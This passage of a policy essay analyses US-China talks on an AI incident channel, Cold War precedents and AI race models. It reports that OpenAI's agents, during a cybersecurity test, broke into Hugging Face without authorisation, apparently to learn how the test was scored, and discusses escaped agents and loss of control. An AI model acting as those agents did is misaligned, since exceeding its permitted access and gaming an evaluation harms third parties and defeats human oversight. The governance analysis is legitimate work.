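On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the incident channel as agreed but not yet running.

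At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of relations and quoted a Chinese saying that the future is bright but the road is winding, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and discussed AI. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on minimum safeguards, but this needs confirmation because the Chinese account does not mention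 any such agreement.

There is no public confirmation that the promised exchange between officials took place. They may have held it quietly in Shenzhen, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But China's commerce ministry did announce another meeting that month, saying that the Board of Trade, which grew out of the same series of summits, had held its first session by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next AI exchange as scheduled for November. Most likely, the exchange was late or was too slight for either government to announce.

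There is also no evidence yet that the incident channel works. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has reported testing it or sending a message on it.

### What an incident channel needs

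The two governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks are a useful model. A country must notify the organisation if it judges that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread to other countries, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

Officials could apply a similar test to AI by asking whether an event did serious damage, whether the developer lost control of the system, whether the system reached computers outside the developer's own, and whether another government might mistake the event for an attack. The wording would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not authorised the attack, and the agents reached another company's computers.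 Two of the answers would therefore be yes, and Washington would have had to tell Beijing. Under Bessent's test, which covers incidents that could threaten national security, American officials could reasonably have said nothing.

The companies that build the models also have to report incidents to their own governments. California's 2025 safety law requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal lacked a role for the private sector.

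Each government then needs a contact point whose staff will always answer. American and Chinese officials have a poor record of reaching each other in crises. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, and his ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China has suspended military contacts several times to show displeasure, but a safety channel is most valuable when relations are bad.

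The channel's staff would benefit from practice. The operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every day, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. The staff also need technical knowledge, or quick access to people who have it. Bessent's and He's trade teams negotiated the channel, but neither tests AI models.

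The third requirement is a time limit. The health rules give a government 24 hours to report an outbreak after assessing it. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents are much stricter and give companies only hours. An agent can copy itself or attack thousands of computers within minutes, so a government that waited 15 days for a company's report would warn its rival too late. It would have to send the first message before anyone understood the cause, and correct it later.

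Finally, governments need a reason to tell the truth. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape and damage a Chinese bank's network. Telling Beijing would do Washington 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets. If Washington stays silent, Beijing might trace the damage to the United States and mistake it for a deliberate attack, which would do Washington 30 units of harm. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, silence does 3 units of harm on average, so Washington does better to report. The average falls to 1.5 units if the chance is only 5 per cent, and Washington then has reason to hide the accident.

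Better detection therefore gives governments more reason to report honestly, and so does a promise not to punish them for what they report. South Africa had no such promise when it quickly reported a new variant of the Covid virus in November 2021, and dozens of countries responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. An American government that reported an AI accident could similarly face lawsuits and demands for tighter rules, while a Chinese one might expect new sanctions on the company responsible.

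The receiving government also has to believe the message. A state could launch a cyberattack and then report it as an accident, so an alert would be more convincing if it came with technical evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. But those records could reveal how the model works. American officials avoided the same problem with locks for nuclear weapons by describing the idea but not the circuits. Officials might be able to do something similar for AI by sharing the addresses an agent had attacked and the methods it had used, but not the model itself.

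### Why the governments agreed

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most dramatic explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test would be scored. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his staff first tried to defend the site with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. He said they then succeeded with an open model from China.

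Trump and Xi had discussed a dialogue two months before the attack, so the attack cannot have started the talks, but it probably influenced what the Americans asked for. The risks Bessent listed in September included escaped agents, which could no longer be dismissed as science fiction. But Bessent did not treat the attack as a reason for new rules. He blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents, and said AI companies were free to slow down whenever they liked.

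Many people in those companies were asking for that, but with the government's help. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged Washington to support international work on ways to control how fast AI systems develop their successors. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

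Amodei and Altman made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested that countries begin with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to check each other's promises, and after that set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can slow down in a race.

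Both men had interests in the matter. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies can most easily afford a system of extensive testing and verification. Delangue, who runs a site for open models, told the Council that the greater danger was a handful of companies and countries controlling AI. As with Feigenbaum, having an interest is not evidence of bad faith, and slowing down would also cost Anthropic and OpenAI money.

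The Security Council session can at most partly explain the alert system, because Bessent had proposed it three days earlier. The letter and Amodei's essay came early enough to have an effect, but there is no sign that they changed American policy on the speed of development. The incident channel does not slow development. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies write rules in their own favour.

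Ordinary summit bargaining explains the timing better. The people who negotiated the AI agreement were also trying to extend a trade truce due to expire in November, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treated the New York talks as part of their economic consultations. Washington wanted China to buy more farm goods and deliver more rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests included looser chip controls. The negotiators put off the hardest of these questions and extended the truce only until 10 January 2027.

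Leaders who cannot settle their main disputes still want something to announce. Agreeing to a dialogue and an unspecified channel gave them that without committing either government to spend much or give anything up. The Chinese ministry listed the AI agreement seventh of eight results, followed by the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo.

But bargaining does not explain why the two sides chose a warning system for accidents rather than, say, a conference on AI in medicine. They probably chose the subject partly because they feared a shared danger, and they timed the announcement for the summit. If that is right, a quarrel over trade could disrupt the channel until it has its own staff and routine. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, made a similar point in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). He said the stress on working-level contacts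 and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship.

### Obstacles to a stronger agreement

Trump has rejected global rules on AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. He claimed that China held the same position.

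Although Roytburg sees a gap between this public stance and Bessent's private diplomacy, the two are compatible because a communication line between two governments is not a global rule and does not restrict any company. Trump's position is a much greater obstacle to the limits and inspections that Amodei wants than to such a line. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. This is unusually direct evidence that the race can weaken safety policy, since a president gave it as his reason. It would count as crowding out only if he had also turned down a definite Chinese offer. Wang's proposal to discuss common rules came a month later and gave no details, and the United States has not published a reply.

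Accusations of copying are another source of distrust. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The dispute did not stop the talks, and Bessent proposed the alert system twelve days later.

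It could still make the channel less useful. A Chinese company whose model had caused an accident might hesitate to hand over records that could show how it trained the model. American companies might be equally unwilling to share detailed safety tests with firms they accuse of theft.

Chinese commentators see a contradiction in American policy. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen meeting, supported the dialogue but complained that Washington calls for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. It argued that cooperation should come first and competition should stay within limits. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Xi still met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI safety, which suggests that Beijing, like Washington, is willing to separate AI safety from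 export controls when it suits.

The complaint has some merit, because a country short of chips will naturally suspect that a proposal to slow down is meant to keep it behind. Amodei gave China grounds for that suspicion when he wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. But the complaint also serves China's interests, because Beijing would want the chips regardless of their effect on safety.

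China has meanwhile been building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It started work a year later with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it as a way for developing countries to share in AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries share that worry, whatever they think of China, and the American chip rule of November gave them a new example of such denial.

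A separate Chinese organisation could make worldwide rules harder to agree on if its members adopt one set of standards and America's partners adopt another. It threatens the incident channel less, because that needs only two governments. Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who criticised the race argument against regulation, proposes in his Caixin article that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a model. Bessent had named testing before release as a subject for the dialogue two weeks earlier, so the two governments would not have to settle their dispute over global rules before discussing it.

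## Which features went with lost cooperation

The table answers the seven questions for twelve episodes. The answers are short judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Episode | Could outsiders see? | Did assessors gain from alarm? | One winner expected? | Danger to both? | Safety separable from capability? | Channels and room at home? | Frightening incident? | What became of safety cooperation |
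|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Not until 1961 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Limited | U-2 shot down | Pause in nuclear tests, no treaty |
| Joint moon landing, 1961–63 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Congress hostile | No | Failed |
| Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cuban missile crisis | Agreed and kept |
| Full test ban, 1958–63 | Not small underground tests | Yes | No | Partly | No, inspectors might see secrets | Partly | Cuban missile crisis | Failed |
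| Nuclear locks, 1962 | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, for the idea | Not needed | No | US described the idea in public |
| Naval rules, 1972 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Collisions | Agreed and mostly kept |
| Germ weapons treaty, 1972 | No | Yes, in Moscow | No | Partly | No | Yes | Not before signing | Agreed, then broken |
| Astronaut rescue and docking, 1968–75 | Yes | Yes | Not after 1969 | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes | Deaths of crews | Agreed and carried out |
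| Fifth Generation, 1981–92 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the US | No | Not tested | Yes | No | None sought |
| Memory chips, 1985–99 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, from emissions | Yes | Yes, by 1999 | No | Emissions target met |
| US–China nuclear security, from the 1990s | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Lost twice | Spying charges | Started, then stopped twice |
| US–China AI, December 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes, for many Americans | Yes | For some measures | Yes, within limits | Hugging Face break-in | Channel agreed, not yet shown to work |

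Three of these rows show cooperation that was offered or begun but then failed: the joint moon landing, the full test ban and the US–China work on nuclear security. The germ weapons treaty failed because one party cheated.

### Exaggerated threats

The missile gap years suggest that exaggerating a threat does not crowd out safety cooperation. In that period, Washington and Moscow stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years. In December 1959 they also signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and lets countries inspect each other's stations. During the Fifth Generation scare, American scientists kept working with the Japanese institute that Feigenbaum had described as a threat to American prosperity.

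Cooperation did worse in some cases where the threat was real or where Americans underestimated it. The Soviet Union was ahead in spaceflight when Khrushchev turned down a joint Moon landing in 1961. When American officials signed the treaty banning germ weapons, they did not know how large the Soviet programme that violated it would become.

As the payoff example suggests, a government deciding whether to cooperate has to judge what its rival will do and what it would gain by winning alone. An inflated missile count need not change either judgement, and it can make an agreement look more useful. Threat inflation therefore explains wasted money better than it explains lost cooperation, although the historical record cannot show offers that governments were too afraid to make.

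The people who assessed the threat gained from alarm in nearly every case, so that feature also does little to predict whether cooperation was lost. The US Navy had as much to gain from a large Soviet fleet as the Air Force had from a large Soviet missile force, yet the US and Soviet navies signed an agreement that lasted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the AI race story persists because companies want less oversight and politicians prefer simple stories. That could explain why a scare lasts, but not why only some scares allow cooperation.

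### Checking, and the belief in one winner

The ability to check the other side's promise mattered only for agreements that limited something. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that both sides could detect. Nobody could check compliance with the germ weapons treaty, and the Soviet Union broke it. The hotline and the nuclear locks needed no inspection. Being able to see a rival's technology did not prevent the Fifth Generation scare.

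The belief that only one side can win predicts less than the payoff example implies. It fits the joint landing, which would have meant sharing the prize and never happened, and the docking mission, which went ahead after the Americans had won. But the two countries agreed on rules for space and on rescuing astronauts while both were still trying to reach the moon first. The belief seems to obstruct cooperation on the contested technology more than on the dangers around it, though the two are harder to separate with AI.

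### Shared danger, separable knowledge and room at home

Every lasting agreement in the table dealt with a harm that both sides could suffer, so shared danger looks close to necessary. The Baruch Plan shows that it is not enough. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Few people doubted the danger, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to Hatz, later researchers have blamed Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance, as well as worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics.

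Whether safety knowledge could be separated from sensitive technology matches the record of cooperation better than any other feature. Rivals shared weather data, the idea of a nuclear lock, the shape of a docking ring and targets for cleaner chip factories, but they did not share moon rockets or let inspectors roam near nuclear sites. The main exception is the US–China work on nuclear security, which stopped even though sharing how to guard nuclear material reveals much less than sharing how to design a warhead.

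Separability is also partly a choice. The Apollo–Soyuz engineers designed their docking system to be easy to share. A feature that people can design is more useful to a negotiator than one they have to wait for. But it is harder to use as a predictor, because anyone looking back at a successful exchange will tend to find that the knowledge was separable.

Domestic politics explains most of the cases that separability does not. Charges of Chinese spying ended the laboratory exchanges in 1999, and Congress was ready to oppose a joint moon landing in 1963. Leaders needed more political support at home for measures that were more public. Kennedy's officials could describe nuclear locks in a lecture without asking Congress, and naval officers kept meeting quietly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Communication channels are weaker evidence of why cooperation succeeded or failed, because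 governments tend to build them once they already want to cooperate.

Frightening incidents helped cooperation in some cases and hurt it in others. The Cuban missile crisis sped up the hotline agreement, and collisions at sea led to the naval talks. But the shooting down of the U-2 wrecked a summit, and the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk led to 13 years of argument instead of inspections. Leaders seem to cooperate after an incident when both sides see it as a failure that could happen to either of them. If one side sees a hostile act or a cover-up, the incident makes agreement harder. Cooperation doesn't require an incident either, since no accident preceded the chipmakers' emissions target.

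Shared danger, separable knowledge and domestic room therefore survive the comparison, and agreements that contain limits also need a way to check them.

### Does openness help?

Openness between rivals, which many people who want safety cooperation also favor, has a mixed historical record. Satellite photographs ended the missile gap scare and later let both superpowers count each other's missiles under the 1972 arms treaty. But in 1961 they also allowed Washington to announce how weak the Soviet Union was, a few months before Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba.

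*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety.

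The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 each expect to win half the time if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety from 100 to 99 per cent would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where that team wins. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

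Now suppose each team knows both capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose 50 per cent safety, the other team could overtake it by choosing just under 20 per cent. The other team would take that risk, because it places no value on a rival's victory and so prefers even a small chance of its own success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 30 per cent, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Larger leads are safer, and a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 per cent.

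If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risk than a strong one. With these numbers, a team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The table gives the risk of disaster in this case and in a second case with less enmity, where capability also matters less.

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
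| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Part of the finding reverses in the second column. When enmity is low and skimping on safety brings a large advantage, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are still the safest, but real companies cannot choose this because they test their own models.

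These results depend on several assumptions. The teams choose once, and they cannot make agreements or check each other's safety. Only one team wins, and only that team can cause a disaster. Information in the model means knowing who is ahead, so the model doesn't cover inspectors who report whether a rival is keeping a promise. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and suggest that sharing technology or merging projects could reduce enmity.

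Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing competitors take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a race in which unsafe development was faster, and tested whether they responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position. As the title indicates, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game differs greatly from a race between governments or companies, but the result fits the model.

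Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a more complete kind of openness. He models three AI companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. From a scenario by the AI Futures Project, he takes the assumption that racing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In his model, a common limit on research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent.

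In this model, companies slow down to the coordinated pace if they all publish their discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead by moving faster, and each company's research makes the technology it uses more dangerous. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some work private. Gan also notes that published findings reach foreign rivals. They would reach criminals too, a danger the model leaves out because it treats catastrophe as a loss of control.

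The two models give different results because they assume that rivals share different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close behind can encourage risk, while access to the rival's discoveries removes the lead that both were competing for. Neither model covers the kind of openness that helped most in the Cold War, evidence that the other side was keeping its word. For Washington and Beijing, that evidence and prompt reports of accidents look more useful than further comparisons of who is ahead, which public test scores already provide.

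### US–China relations in December 2026

The surviving features favour narrow agreements between the United States and China. Both governments acknowledge a shared danger, and in November they apparently went a little further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. He told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered only nuclear weapons. The evidence for the broader agreement so far is Bessent's interview, since the official Chinese account records only Xi's view that AI must stay under human control.

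A promise to keep humans involved is easy to offer because it gives away no technology, but it is very hard to check. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Incident alerts are also easy to share without revealing capabilities, at least until the other side asks for technical proof. Exchanging methods for testing models would be harder, because a good test can show a developer what to improve.

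Domestic political room for cooperation is less secure. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If trade talks go badly, the incident channel will resemble the naval agreement if officials keep it open, and will look more like the nuclear security work if it closes.

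A limit on AI development faces much worse conditions. There is no agreed way to check compliance, and many Americans believe there will be a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The historical pattern suggests that countries will agree on warnings and simple rules of conduct, as in 1963 and 1972, but not on a counterpart to the full test ban.

In May 2026, Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards because the United States was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). There is some precedent for this, since the United States was well ahead in missiles when the Soviet Union signed the agreements of 1963. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly when the Baruch Plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the later treaty against the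 spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. A rival may agree to talks because it is behind but still refuse terms that would preserve the other side's lead.

### Where the comparison is weak

Governments owned the missiles and ran the space programmes, but private companies build the leading AI models. An American president can promise to warn China of an accident, but would depend on a company to notice and report it. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted a voluntary White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and in his model it does not slow the race. The chipmakers' emissions target is a closer precedent than any Cold War treaty because companies negotiated it. But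 those companies had common suppliers and feared regulation, and none of them thought that meeting the target might mean losing the whole industry to a competitor.

Research on safety also overlaps with research on capability. Training an AI system to reliably follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Nuclear locks had no such overlap, so the history of sharing them may be too optimistic a guide to sharing AI safety research.

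Even evidence about danger can be commercially valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. If a company withholds such evidence from American competitors, the US government will find it hard to share that evidence with Beijing.

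Software is harder to inspect than a missile silo, so many researchers suggest tracking AI chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Hatz reports that one of them, Mauricio Baker, thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. However, chips are easier to hide than uranium because they do not give off radiation. Someone can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with uranium, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

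AI progress is also speeding up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

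The naval agreement took four years from the first American proposal to the signing. If AI advances at twice its old pace, four years of talks would span as much progress as eight years did before. A treaty that named particular models or abilities could be obsolete before anyone signed it. An agreement about events, such as an AI system breaking into another country's computers, should last longer. Governments can also act within months when they are frightened enough, as they did with the hotline.

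### Limits of the method

Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, but the table has only twelve rows, so many other rules would fit it as well as the one that survived. The rows are also not independent. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the hotline and the partial test ban within two months of each other in 1963, after the same crisis. The germ weapons treaty, the naval rules and the agreement for the joint space flight all date from seven weeks in 1972. Good relations between leaders could alone explain these five agreements. That explanation would then have to account mainly for the nuclear locks, the astronaut rescue agreement and the chipmakers' target.

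The bias towards famous episodes also affects the last column, because quiet exchanges between rival laboratories, or proposals abandoned inside a ministry, might show a different pattern. Hatz notes a related warning from the philosopher Toby Ord that we can't directly observe what would otherwise have happened.

Leaders may also choose whichever analogy fits the policy they already want. Yuen Foong Khong examined this concern in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965, and concluded that analogies did influence the decision. The Korean War led American officials to think that sending troops could work but that invading the North might bring in China, which helps explain the option they chose. However, they picked analogies by surface resemblance and kept them when colleagues pointed out the differences. George Ball, a senior State Department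 official, argued unsuccessfully that the French defeat in Vietnam was a better guide than Korea.

People in the AI debate often make the same mistake by choosing the historical comparison that supports what they already wanted. Those who want a faster American programme cite Sputnik, those who want talks cite the hotline, and sceptics of treaties cite Soviet germ weapons. Each comparison is accurate about something, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which one to use.

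Hatz's review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI is more favourable to analogy. It acknowledges the differences in speed, ownership and inspection, but finds that authors often use the comparison in ways that do not require close similarity. They draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary of deterrence and stability, and for warnings, such as the Baruch Plan's lesson that rivals will resist a scheme that locks in one country's lead. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once considered international control of atomic energy. Most of the works that examine an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, conclude that simply copying the agency would not work.

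This is a fair defence of using analogies as a source of ideas, but a weaker one of using them to predict what governments will do, because prediction does depend on similar causes operating in both cases. The review also favours a positive answer because it included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history. Earlier works focused on the scientists and secrecy of the 1940s, and later ones on treaties and safety regulators. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing so quickly that the most relevant analogy shifts before researchers can finish studying it.
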